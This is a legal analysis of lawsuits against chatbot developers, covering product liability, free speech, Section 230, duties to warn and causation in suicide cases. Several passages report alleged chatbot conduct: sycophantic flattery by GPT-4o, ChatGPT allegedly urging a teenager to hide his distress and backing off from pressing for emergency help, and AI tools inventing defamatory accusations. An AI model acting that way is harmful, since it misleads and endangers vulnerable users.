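Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway accepted both of Garcia's theories as plausible. After the ruling, Google said it strongly disagreed, PhoneArena reported.

One of Garcia's claims was that Google made a component of the app. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the final product and the integration made the product defective. Google said the app contained none of its proprietary technology. Conway agreed that it would not be enough for Character.AI to have used technology *similar* to LaMDA, the language model its founders had developed at Google, since Google had made that technology public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google,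 that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without the cloud services and specialised chips Google provided from 2023. Conway decided that these allegations supported the claim that Google had substantially participated. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into what it wrote.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that any company that lets others build on its language model could now be strictly liable for what they build. The facts alleged against Google are unusual, so a judge could easily rule differently for a company that only licenses out a model. But the worry has some basis, because under the rule Conway applied, the maker of a model that is itself defective can be liable even if it didn't help with the app.

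Garcia's other theory was that Google aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. This requires substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the wrong, so it isn't enough that Google should have known. Google denied both. It also argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, since the wrong requires no knowledge. Conway answered that Garcia could still prove what Google knew. She relied on allegations that Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models and that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects, so safety research helped keep Google in the case. Goldman points out that Google or Character.AI may have fixed the problems after 2021, when Google refused to release LaMDA, and that evidence of this could have changed the result later in the case.

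As for assistance, the Supreme Court held in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) that Twitter had not aided the terrorist group ISIS, which used the platform as everybody else did. Conway thought Google's case was different because it allegedly offered its services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character.AI's needs. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), objected that this "tailoring" meant only that Character.AI had chosen and configured tools that any business could buy. They warned that payment processors and ordinary cloud providers could face similar suits. Their criticism of Conway's reasoning about assistance is fair, but they overlook the test's other requirement, knowledge, which most payment processors would not meet because they have no internal reports about the dangers of a customer's product.

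### The founders and the remaining claims

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that their own ties to Florida were not enough. She argued that Character.AI's ties counted as theirs because they controlled the company so completely that it was merely their alter ego. She would also have to show that they had used the company for a fraudulent or improper purpose and that this caused the injury. She alleged that they founded it to get around Google's safety rules and later left it a shell.

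Conway didn't decide whether this was right. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence and allowed the founders to renew their motions afterwards. They did so that August, as Mealey's reported in *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025), and Garcia opposed one of the motions in December. The timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists no ruling on them before the settlement.

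The negligence claim depended on whether the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, a defendant normally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody or control of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but Conway found no authority for this. Instead she applied a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and is in a position to control it, has to take precautions. She reasoned that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. This part of the ruling doesn't depend on whether software is a product.

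The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants said she should also have alleged a habit of monitoring him or reading warnings, but Conway knew of no such requirement. Garcia's claims for unjust enrichment, for violating Florida's consumer protection law, and for violating a statute on simulated sexual activity with children online also survived. The last did so mainly because neither side had properly argued whether text messages can count as simulated sex.

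Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not let Garcia amend it. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and everything here happened on screens. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, not his mother, who wasn't present for it. Separately, Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

### The refused appeal

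A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually can't appeal until the case is over. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the exception, which lets the judge permit an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer could significantly speed up the case. Character.AI asked for permission to appeal the speech question, and Google asked to appeal the question of aiding and abetting.

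Outside groups tried to support the defendants, but Judge Conway turned down four requests to file briefs, calling such briefs unhelpful (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025). Garcia's side accepted that the speech question might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but argued that an appeal would do little to move the case forward (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025).

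Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons: the case would continue even if the appeal court reversed her, and that court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE, a free speech nonprofit, had argued nearly the opposite in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), saying that the appeal raised a question of pure law whose answer might end the case. Conway's position seems more convincing. How far a chatbot's replies reflect human choices depends partly on how the company trained and instructed it, and nobody had yet gathered evidence on that. Even if the replies were ruled to be speech, Garcia might still have had claims about age checks.

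The defendants would therefore have had to wait for a final judgment before appealing. They agreed to settle in January 2026 instead, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### Did Conway misread the First Amendment?

Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech. He argues that a judge may ask who is speaking, but not whether there is any speech. FIRE adds the good point that people have sued for defamation over chatbots' false statements, as Mark Walters did in Georgia, and only speech can defame anyone. Critics also object to Conway's use of Barrett's opinion. Barrett was writing only for herself, about removing posts, and said that the First Amendment implications "might" be different for some algorithms. That is weak support for doubting that a chatbot's replies are speech.

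In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the digital rights groups CDT and EFF argue that Conway overlooked the people behind the chatbot, including the developers who choose the training data, the workers who rate draft answers, and the users who write the prompts. They compare today's models to ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA asked about other family members when a user mentioned "my mother", but asked about the father himself when a user mentioned "my father". Weizenbaum couldn't have predicted everything ELIZA would say, but its replies still reflected his choices.

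This criticism is a little unfair to Conway, because the company had invoked only its users' right to receive speech, as FIRE acknowledges in a footnote. Goldman suspects that the defendants wanted to avoid describing themselves as publishers because that could hurt them in other cases, such as defamation suits. The more developers present a chatbot's replies as their own expression, the harder it becomes for them to deny responsibility for those replies.

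The critics also worry about what governments could do if chatbot output had no protection. FIRE asks whether officials could forbid AI systems to criticise them. Bloomberg Government reported that Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, rejected a similar warning from CDT, saying that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. FIRE believes that the First Amendment should decide the whole case, and cites decades of rulings that refused to hold broadcasters and musicians liable for how audiences reacted, but CDT and EFF took no position on who should win.

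Goldman also argues against separating design from expression, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and design choices can be expressive too. A month before Conway's order, in a suit over allegedly addictive video games, a federal judge in Illinois rejected one possible defense of the distinction, that some defects can be fixed without changing any content. In a passage that FIRE quotes, the judge compared this argument to banning cliffhangers at the ends of chapters on the theory that moving a chapter heading leaves the book's content alone. The comparison works quite well against claims about human-like mannerisms but less well against claims about age checks. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify age, which weakened Goldman's argument that the First Amendment forbids the government to require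 any age checks online.

### What later plaintiffs can do with it

Conway's order does not bind other judges. Her rulings on product liability and duty of care also applied Florida law, which a California judge can treat as at most a useful comparison.

Conway's ruling on products is probably the most useful part for later plaintiffs. It fits with earlier decisions about apps and social media, and it lets lawyers attribute the harm to a chatbot's features rather than its words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, already cites the case as extending design-based analysis to standalone AI systems. The speech ruling is easier to challenge because Conway faulted the defendants for not explaining their analogies, and the next company can explain them better.

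FIRE fears that early rulings on a new technology tend to shape later ones. Its example is Zeran v. America Online (1997), in which a federal appeals court gave a very broad reading to Section 230, the law shielding online services from liability for other people's content. Hundreds of courts adopted that reasoning. Garcia, however, never reached an appeals court.

The order may have mattered more for the lawsuits it encouraged. Goldman predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would see it as a reason to file more cases, and within six months they had filed the Raines' case and the seven November suits against OpenAI. The timing doesn't prove that the order caused these suits, since the families had their own reasons to sue. But the order did show their lawyers that a complaint based on a chatbot's design could survive a motion to dismiss and reach discovery.

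## Which defences are still undecided?

Later defendants could repeat the arguments Conway rejected and add some that she did not have to consider. Courts have ruled on few of those arguments. National Law Review predicted in May 2026 that four of the basic questions would probably reach appeal courts before the end of the decade. The coordinated ChatGPT cases could resolve several of these questions at once for the families involved, but Judge Schulman had apparently not ruled on any demurrer by 1 December, when KQED reported on the families' dispute with OpenAI.

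On 13 April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss Lyons v. OpenAI, the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide, but he did not consider whether OpenAI was liable. The ruling was narrower than the Courthouse News headline, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, might suggest. OpenAI had argued that the federal case should give way because the estate of Soelberg's mother was already suing in state court over the same events. Under the Colorado River doctrine, a federal judge may in exceptional circumstances stand aside for a parallel state case. Seeborg kept the case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve it, and he criticised OpenAI for "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law". The company can still raise all the defences that follow.

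### Is a chatbot a service or a product?

Sellers of services, such as doctors and architects, are normally liable only if they were careless, whereas the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. OpenAI therefore has good reason to call ChatGPT a service. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would probably not end the families' lawsuits, although National Law Review says it would be "dispositive". The families also sue for negligence, which covers services too, and under California's Unfair Competition Law. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would still hurt them, because they would have to prove carelessness and OpenAI would no longer have to justify its design under the risk-benefit test.

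Google makes a broader argument in the Gemini case, which Joel Gavalas brought over his son's suicide. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google told the court that the complaint makes allegations about design but that its claims are really about what Gemini wrote. Google also argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability, Mealey's reports in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). If that is right, Gavalas could lose his product liability claims even if the Gemini app counts as a product.

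Google can point to Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, a 1991 decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. Two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished the book from navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. It also said that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product.

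Plaintiffs can reply that Google, unlike a publisher printing somebody else's manuscript, built the system that composes each answer. Their claims are strongest against features they can describe without quoting the chatbot, such as a missing age check. Much of the litigation over GPT-4o depends on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. This is a harder case because the tendency shows only in what the model writes. But a model can flatter people about anything, so a plaintiff who objects to the flattery isn't objecting to a particular idea.

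No judge seems to have ruled on Google's motion. Conway's order still appears to be the only ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. It covers defects in an app's design but not the ideas expressed in the app.

### Does the First Amendment protect the output?

The First Amendment limits civil suits as well as prosecutions, because a court that awards damages is imposing a penalty. Conway did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, and the judge in San Jose could also avoid the question by accepting Google's argument. Google argues that product claims about ideas have consistently failed, so courts have not had to answer the "difficult" constitutional questions.

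The question may be harder to avoid in the Florida State University case. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, alleges that ChatGPT helped Phoenix Ikner plan it. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), a commentary in the libertarian magazine Reason, replies that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that didn't obviously show murderous intent. American law protects most factual information even though some readers will misuse it. In October 2026 Joshi told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

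Joshi has some support from Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, a 1997 appeal ruling about a manual for contract killers. A man had used the book to commit three murders, and the court let the victims' relatives sue the publisher for aiding him. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and Joshi would have great trouble showing that OpenAI had a similar intent. The free speech defence is weaker against her claim that OpenAI should have alerted somebody, because that claim doesn't depend on punishing anything ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI responds to that claim by denying that it had a duty to act.

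Even if chatbot output is speech, people can sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including accusations of sexual assault that he says the tools invented. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard, Google's 2023 chatbot. However, Adams (2026) lists the statements the suit is based on in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, and they all date from August to October 2025, well after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

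A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must ultimately prove this about the people responsible for the publication. This is difficult with a chatbot because nobody reads its replies before they go out. Starbuck argues that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements.

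He also relies on alleged admissions by the AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" and had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck describes its AI as routinely wrong about him and then asks the court to believe it. Adams let both admissions count for now because a Delaware plaintiff only has to show that success is possible. Starbuck might have had more trouble under the stricter federal standard. The admissions are very poor evidence, since a chatbot can make up a number of users as easily as it can make up a criminal record. The letters could be much better evidence, but Adams had not seen them and did not know which statements they covered.

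The ruling does little to settle the free speech question. Google disputed only damages, publication and actual malice, and it assumed for this motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. Adams took no position on whether it can. In Mark Walters's case against OpenAI, Judge Tracie Cason had found neither negligence nor actual malice, as ABA Journal reported. By then both sides had gathered evidence, and Walters had none that anybody at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Starbuck can use his warnings to distinguish his case from Walters's.

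### Who supplied the words?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A service therefore has no protection for material it helped to create.

Google used this law in September 2026 to get a suit over cryptocurrency scam apps in its Play Store dismissed by a federal judge in California, although the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The scammers had supplied those apps, so a chatbot developer using the same defence would have to show that someone outside the company similarly supplied its model's replies.

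A company relying on Section 230 could argue that the author of a chatbot's output is the user, or the people who wrote the training data. In Walters, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and cited terms of use that give users the rights to their output and make them "responsible" for it. OpenAI was disputing that it had published anything, and the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. But a company could easily make the same argument under Section 230 to show that the user is the author.

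The words "in part" are a serious obstacle to this defence. Users write prompts, but they don't choose the sentences in the reply, many of which appear in no training document. In 2008 the federal appeals court covering California ruled that Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, had no protection for the answers it required users to give about their sex and whether they had children, because it had helped to develop those answers. The site kept its protection for whatever users typed into an open comment box. A developer that trains a model to compose replies contributes far more to the text than a site that writes a questionnaire.

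No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes itself. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss Starbuck in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) and conclude that it does not. A National Law Review article also calls the defence very unlikely to succeed. Google left it out of its motion in Starbuck, which is consistent with these views, although Google may have had tactical reasons for saving the argument. The defence would be more convincing for a chatbot that searches the web and quotes a page word for word, since the page's author wrote those words.

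A developer that used this defence could hardly also call the replies its own expression, but it could still invoke its users' right to receive speech, as Character.AI did.

### Must a developer protect strangers from its users?

People generally have no legal duty to control what others do or to warn about them, but a special relationship can create one. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. California's highest court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. A later statute limits this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

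In the Florida State University case, OpenAI denies that it had a duty and also claims ignorance. Joshi says Ikner's conversations would have alerted any reasonable person, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that she thinks OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to let someone know when police might need to investigate. As of early December, the court does not seem to have ruled on OpenAI's September 2026 motion.

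The argument that a developer did not know of the risk is much weaker in the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, the British Columbia town where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff discussed telling the police and decided against it. In seven complaints filed on 29 April, families alleged that OpenAI and Sam Altman had ignored employees' warnings.

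OpenAI has asked for the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to be dismissed, and a less redacted version of its motion became public on 7 December. OpenAI denies having a therapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs allege that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier to obtain violent content. OpenAI replies that Van Rootselaar disliked the new version and that her use then fell by more than 90 per cent, as IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports. These figures may help OpenAI defend ChatGPT's design, but they have little bearing on whether the company should have called the police after banning her.

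OpenAI could reasonably argue that a duty to report every flagged user to the police would expose too many innocent people. If ChatGPT had 700 million users a week and a detector wrongly flagged one harmless user in 100,000, OpenAI would report 7,000 innocent people every week. A duty to report only accounts that employees had reviewed and thought dangerous would lead to far fewer reports. The comparison with therapists also has limits for the families, because even a therapist might have had no duty to warn if Van Rootselaar named no target.

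They could avoid that comparison by arguing that OpenAI helped to create the danger. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), California's highest court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers in separate cars raced to find him, and one forced a third driver off the road, killing him. The station had encouraged the race, although it did not control its listeners. Conway likewise based the duty in Garcia on the risk the defendants had created by releasing the app. Her ruling may help Joshi because she was applying Florida law, but she considered only a duty to a user.

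An emergency order from April 2026 comes closest to a ruling on whether developers owe a duty to strangers. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence. Judge Kahn in San Francisco ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it had refused to act for months. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. If Edelson is right, though, OpenAI had a warning about a specific person, so the woman would have a stronger argument for a duty than someone hurt in an attack on strangers.

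### What if the user broke the rules?

OpenAI argues that it isn't responsible for what happens when ChatGPT users break the terms of use they accepted. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it cited terms that bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm.

This defence has limits. In California, misuse that a company could foresee doesn't completely defeat a strict liability claim, and OpenAI's rule against self-harm is some evidence that it foresaw that misuse. Minors can also cancel most contracts. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, never agreed to the terms, so she could hardly have broken them. Still, a jury that divides responsibility between a company and an adult user could well hold a breach against the user and reduce the damages. No judge appears to have decided whether breaking the terms bars a claim for an injury caused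 by a chatbot.

Two defamation judges reached different results, at different stages of their cases, on whether a developer can rely on warnings that its chatbot may be wrong. Cason relied partly on OpenAI's disclaimers when she ruled against Walters, after evidence had shown what users saw. Adams would not consider Google's disclaimers yet because she could not tell what they contained, how prominent they were or who had seen them. A general warning about accuracy would be of limited use against most of the families, because they complain that ChatGPT fostered dependence or delusion.

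### Could federal law displace these claims?

Congress can override state law, including claims for damages, either expressly or by passing a statute that conflicts with it. Developers can argue that juries in fifty states should not set different rules for a product that works the same way everywhere. Plaintiffs can reply that car makers have long faced such juries, and that any change should come from Congress. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't abolish injury claims under state law. A company would need a federal statute or a valid regulation that displaces them.

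*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports what seems to be the only ruling so far. In September 2026 a federal judge held that the court had no jurisdiction over Florida's consumer protection claims, even though they relied on violations of a federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. Complete preemption allows federal courts to hear state-law claims in a few fields, such as employee benefit plans, where federal law replaces state law so thoroughly that those claims count as federal ones. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption, which is a defence to the claim itself, before the state judge.

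### Where each issue stood in early December 2026

"Decided" here means that a statute or a binding appeal ruling answers the question.

| Issue | Standing | Main authority or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Must a public figure prove actual malice? | Decided: yes | US Supreme Court, 1964 |
| Does Section 230 protect content that a service helped create? | Decided: no | Text of the statute |
| Is a chatbot app a product when the alleged defect is in its design? | Decided once at trial-court level: yes | Garcia, under Florida law |
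| Is ChatGPT a product? | Undecided | Coordinated ChatGPT cases |
| Can a developer assert its users' right to receive speech? | Decided once at trial-court level: yes | Garcia |
| Is chatbot output protected speech? | Undecided | Left open in Garcia; Gemini and Florida State University cases |
| Can AI output be defamatory? | Undecided in Starbuck | Google assumed that it can |
| Does Section 230 cover text that a model composes? | Undecided | Google did not raise it in Starbuck |
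| Does a developer owe its users a duty of care? | Decided once at trial-court level: yes | Garcia, under Florida law |
| Must a developer warn about or control a dangerous user? | Undecided | Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge cases |
| Does breaking the terms of use bar an injured user's claim? | Undecided | Raine |
| Does complete preemption move a state's consumer claims to federal court? | Decided once at trial-court level: no | Florida's suit against OpenAI |
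| Does federal law defeat state injury claims? | Undecided | No ruling on ordinary preemption |
| Must the Soelberg estate's federal suit wait for the state case? | Decided once at trial-court level: no | Lyons |

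## Can a plaintiff prove that a chatbot caused the harm?

A family that defeats these defences still has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Lawyers split this into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. Both sides in a cigarette suit now generally accept that smoking causes lung cancer, so they argue about whether it caused a particular smoker's illness, but in most chatbot suits both questions are open.

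The suits over medical advice are an exception, because doctors already know, for instance, that people with epilepsy can die if they stop taking their medicine. A family that blames months of conversations with a chatbot for a suicide or psychosis has no such medical knowledge to rely on.

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal, traces the test to Mitchell v. Gonzales, a 1991 California Supreme Court ruling. A substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. A defendant must also pay for harm to an unusually fragile person, even if a less fragile person would have been unharmed. OpenAI therefore can't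 win just by showing that a user was already ill, but the family still has to prove that ChatGPT's bad behavior was a substantial factor in the harm.

### Suicide as an intervening act

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's wrong and the death. This "suicide rule" was strict. In a 1930 Washington case, Harvey Arsnow's widow sued a taxi company because he had died by suicide after a taxi severely injured him. The court held that the company could be liable only if Arsnow had acted in delirium or frenzy, or on an uncontrollable impulse resulting from his injuries, and his widow couldn't prove that. Courts also made an exception that allowed claims against defendants such as hospitals, which may know that a patient is suicidal and have a duty to keep the patient safe.

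Washington's highest court narrowed the rule in February 2026 in *Scott v. Amazon.com*. Four people aged 17 to 27 had died by suicide using a product that, according to their families, Amazon kept selling after bereaved parents had warned it about suicides. The court held that suicide does not automatically break the causal chain in such a case, and left a jury to decide whether these deaths were foreseeable. Amazon can still argue that the buyers misused the product. *Washington Court allows claim against Amazon based on plaintiffs' decedent's suicide* (2026), a post on a torts blog, notes that Nevada recently ruled similarly but that many states keep the old rule.

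The reasoning in Scott should help chatbot plaintiffs in Washington because it depends on what the seller knew. The user who died may have told the chatbot developer of the danger, whereas Amazon allegedly knew only that some buyers were at risk.

California, where most of the cases are, treats deliberate and careless conduct differently. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow claimed that threats and accusations had driven her husband to suicide. The court concluded that people who deliberately cause serious distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim understood the act. Liability for negligence was more limited. The judge in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978) told the jury that a careless defendant was not liable if the injured man had "the power to control" the act, but could be liable if he had acted on an uncontrollable impulse. The same judge later ordered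 a new trial, partly because of that instruction, so the instruction is not settled law. A family that could prove intent would avoid the argument about self-control, but it would be very hard to show that OpenAI meant to distress anyone.

California courts are more willing to hold defendants liable when preventing suicide is part of their job. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which a psychologist at a treatment facility judged that a resident named Green was not suicidal, and Green took his own life shortly afterwards. The jury assigned 65 per cent of the fault to the facility and 35 per cent to Green. The facility appealed because the judge had refused to instruct the jury on superseding cause, but it lost.

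OpenAI will probably prefer to compare ChatGPT to the pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*. In that case, Lucas (1988) rejected a claim by parents whose son had died while receiving counselling from their church, because pastors had no legal duty to send him to a psychiatrist. That precedent would help OpenAI against a family that says only that ChatGPT failed to prevent a death, but much less against the Raines, who say that ChatGPT made their son worse.

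A plaintiff doesn't have to rule out other causes, because the substantial factor test allows for several, but proving that the chatbot was one of them is difficult. Techdirt's *Human Problems*, a commentary sympathetic to technology companies, calls these claims "a stretch" because so many overlapping factors contribute to a suicide.

### The two accounts of Adam Raine's death

In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The system flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and over 20 a week by April 2025. Yet it gave the last image Adam uploaded, hours before he died, a self-harm score of 0 per cent.

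The Raines filed before discovery, so they may have produced these scores themselves by running Adam's messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's software could detect, and the family still has to find out what it recorded at the time and whether anyone looked. Their count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT against 213 by Adam is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply that urges somebody to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

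OpenAI responded in November 2025. Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* reports the company's claim that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, he also told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help. The company says ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. It also blames what it calls his misuse of the product. TechSpot reports that, besides the ban on discussing self-harm, OpenAI cites a clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts.

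The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. This is a fair reply to the misuse argument, since ChatGPT kept answering him. A jury could still assign part of the fault to Adam, as the jury did with Green, though it would have to hold him to the standard expected of a 16-year-old.

The two sides disagree less about Adam Raine's history than it appears from their filings. His parents themselves quote a message in which he said he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They need to prove that ChatGPT made a dangerous condition worse, and OpenAI needs to persuade a jury that he would have died anyway.

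The counts of 377 flags and 100 referrals could both be correct. If all the referrals came after Adam first mentioned suicide in December 2024, ChatGPT averaged almost one a day. But by the end he and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day, according to his parents, so a daily referral could easily go unnoticed. What ChatGPT wrote after each referral probably matters more than the total. The Raines allege that a week before Adam's death, ChatGPT backed down and talked about his depression instead of insisting on emergency help. Researchers have begun to study this step by itself, as in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026).

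OpenAI says that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, but it added in a 17 December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

### How many users would have died anyway?

In the papers attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers put the number of weekly ChatGPT users in the United States at 67.7 million. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on anybody's risk and that its users are otherwise like the rest of the population. The expected number of suicides among them in a year is then:

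67,700,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 9,478

That is about 26 a day. The real figure would be somewhat different, because ChatGPT's users don't perfectly represent the country's population, and who they are changes from week to week.

Some of these people would have told ChatGPT how they felt. If one in ten did, roughly 950 people a year would leave behind a chat log about their despair, even if ChatGPT caused none of the deaths. The 33 lawsuits before Judge Schulman took more than a year to accumulate, and some of the plaintiffs are alive. Lawyers could easily have found that many cases even if ChatGPT were harmless.

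There could have been just as many lawsuits if the chatbot were very dangerous. If it increased the risk by 5 per cent, there would be about 470 extra deaths a year, far more than anyone has sued over. If it reduced the risk by 5 per cent, there would be about 470 fewer deaths, and 33 families might still have sued. The number of lawsuits therefore can't show whether the chatbot raises the risk, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

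The number of lawsuits also depends on how many cases lawyers choose to file. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2026), knew of at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025, seven of them over suicides. After the California cases were grouped, OpenAI reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file a number of new ones. The later rise in the total is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT became more dangerous.

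### What a transcript can show

A transcript concerns one person, so it can provide evidence about specific causation that aggregate statistics can't. It shows whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, what the chatbot told the user that the user didn't already know, and whether the user's plans changed after a reply.

The chat transcript is most useful when it shows that someone was about to do something protective and the chatbot discouraged it. The Raines say that Adam wanted someone at home to notice his distress and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. A jury might conclude that he would otherwise have let his family find out, and that they would have got him help in time. The transcript supports the first conclusion, but the second depends on testimony from his family and perhaps from a psychiatrist.

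Short extracts from a conversation can mislead a jury. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 paper on chatbot safety, argues that some users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. If that's right, the jury needs to see the whole conversation. A reply that seems harmless by itself may be the fiftieth to agree with the same false belief, and a shocking reply may come after the chatbot has tried many times to help.

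OpenAI can point out that suicide is very hard to predict. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review that found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. This is a good argument when users hid their intent, but it helps OpenAI little in Raine, where both sides say that Adam spoke openly about suicide.

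The transcript also leaves out most of a person's life. In the Los Angeles social media litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the companies present evidence of other possible causes of a plaintiff's distress, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). When families sue over a chatbot, the developer will probably look for similar evidence in medical and school records.

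### What have studies found?

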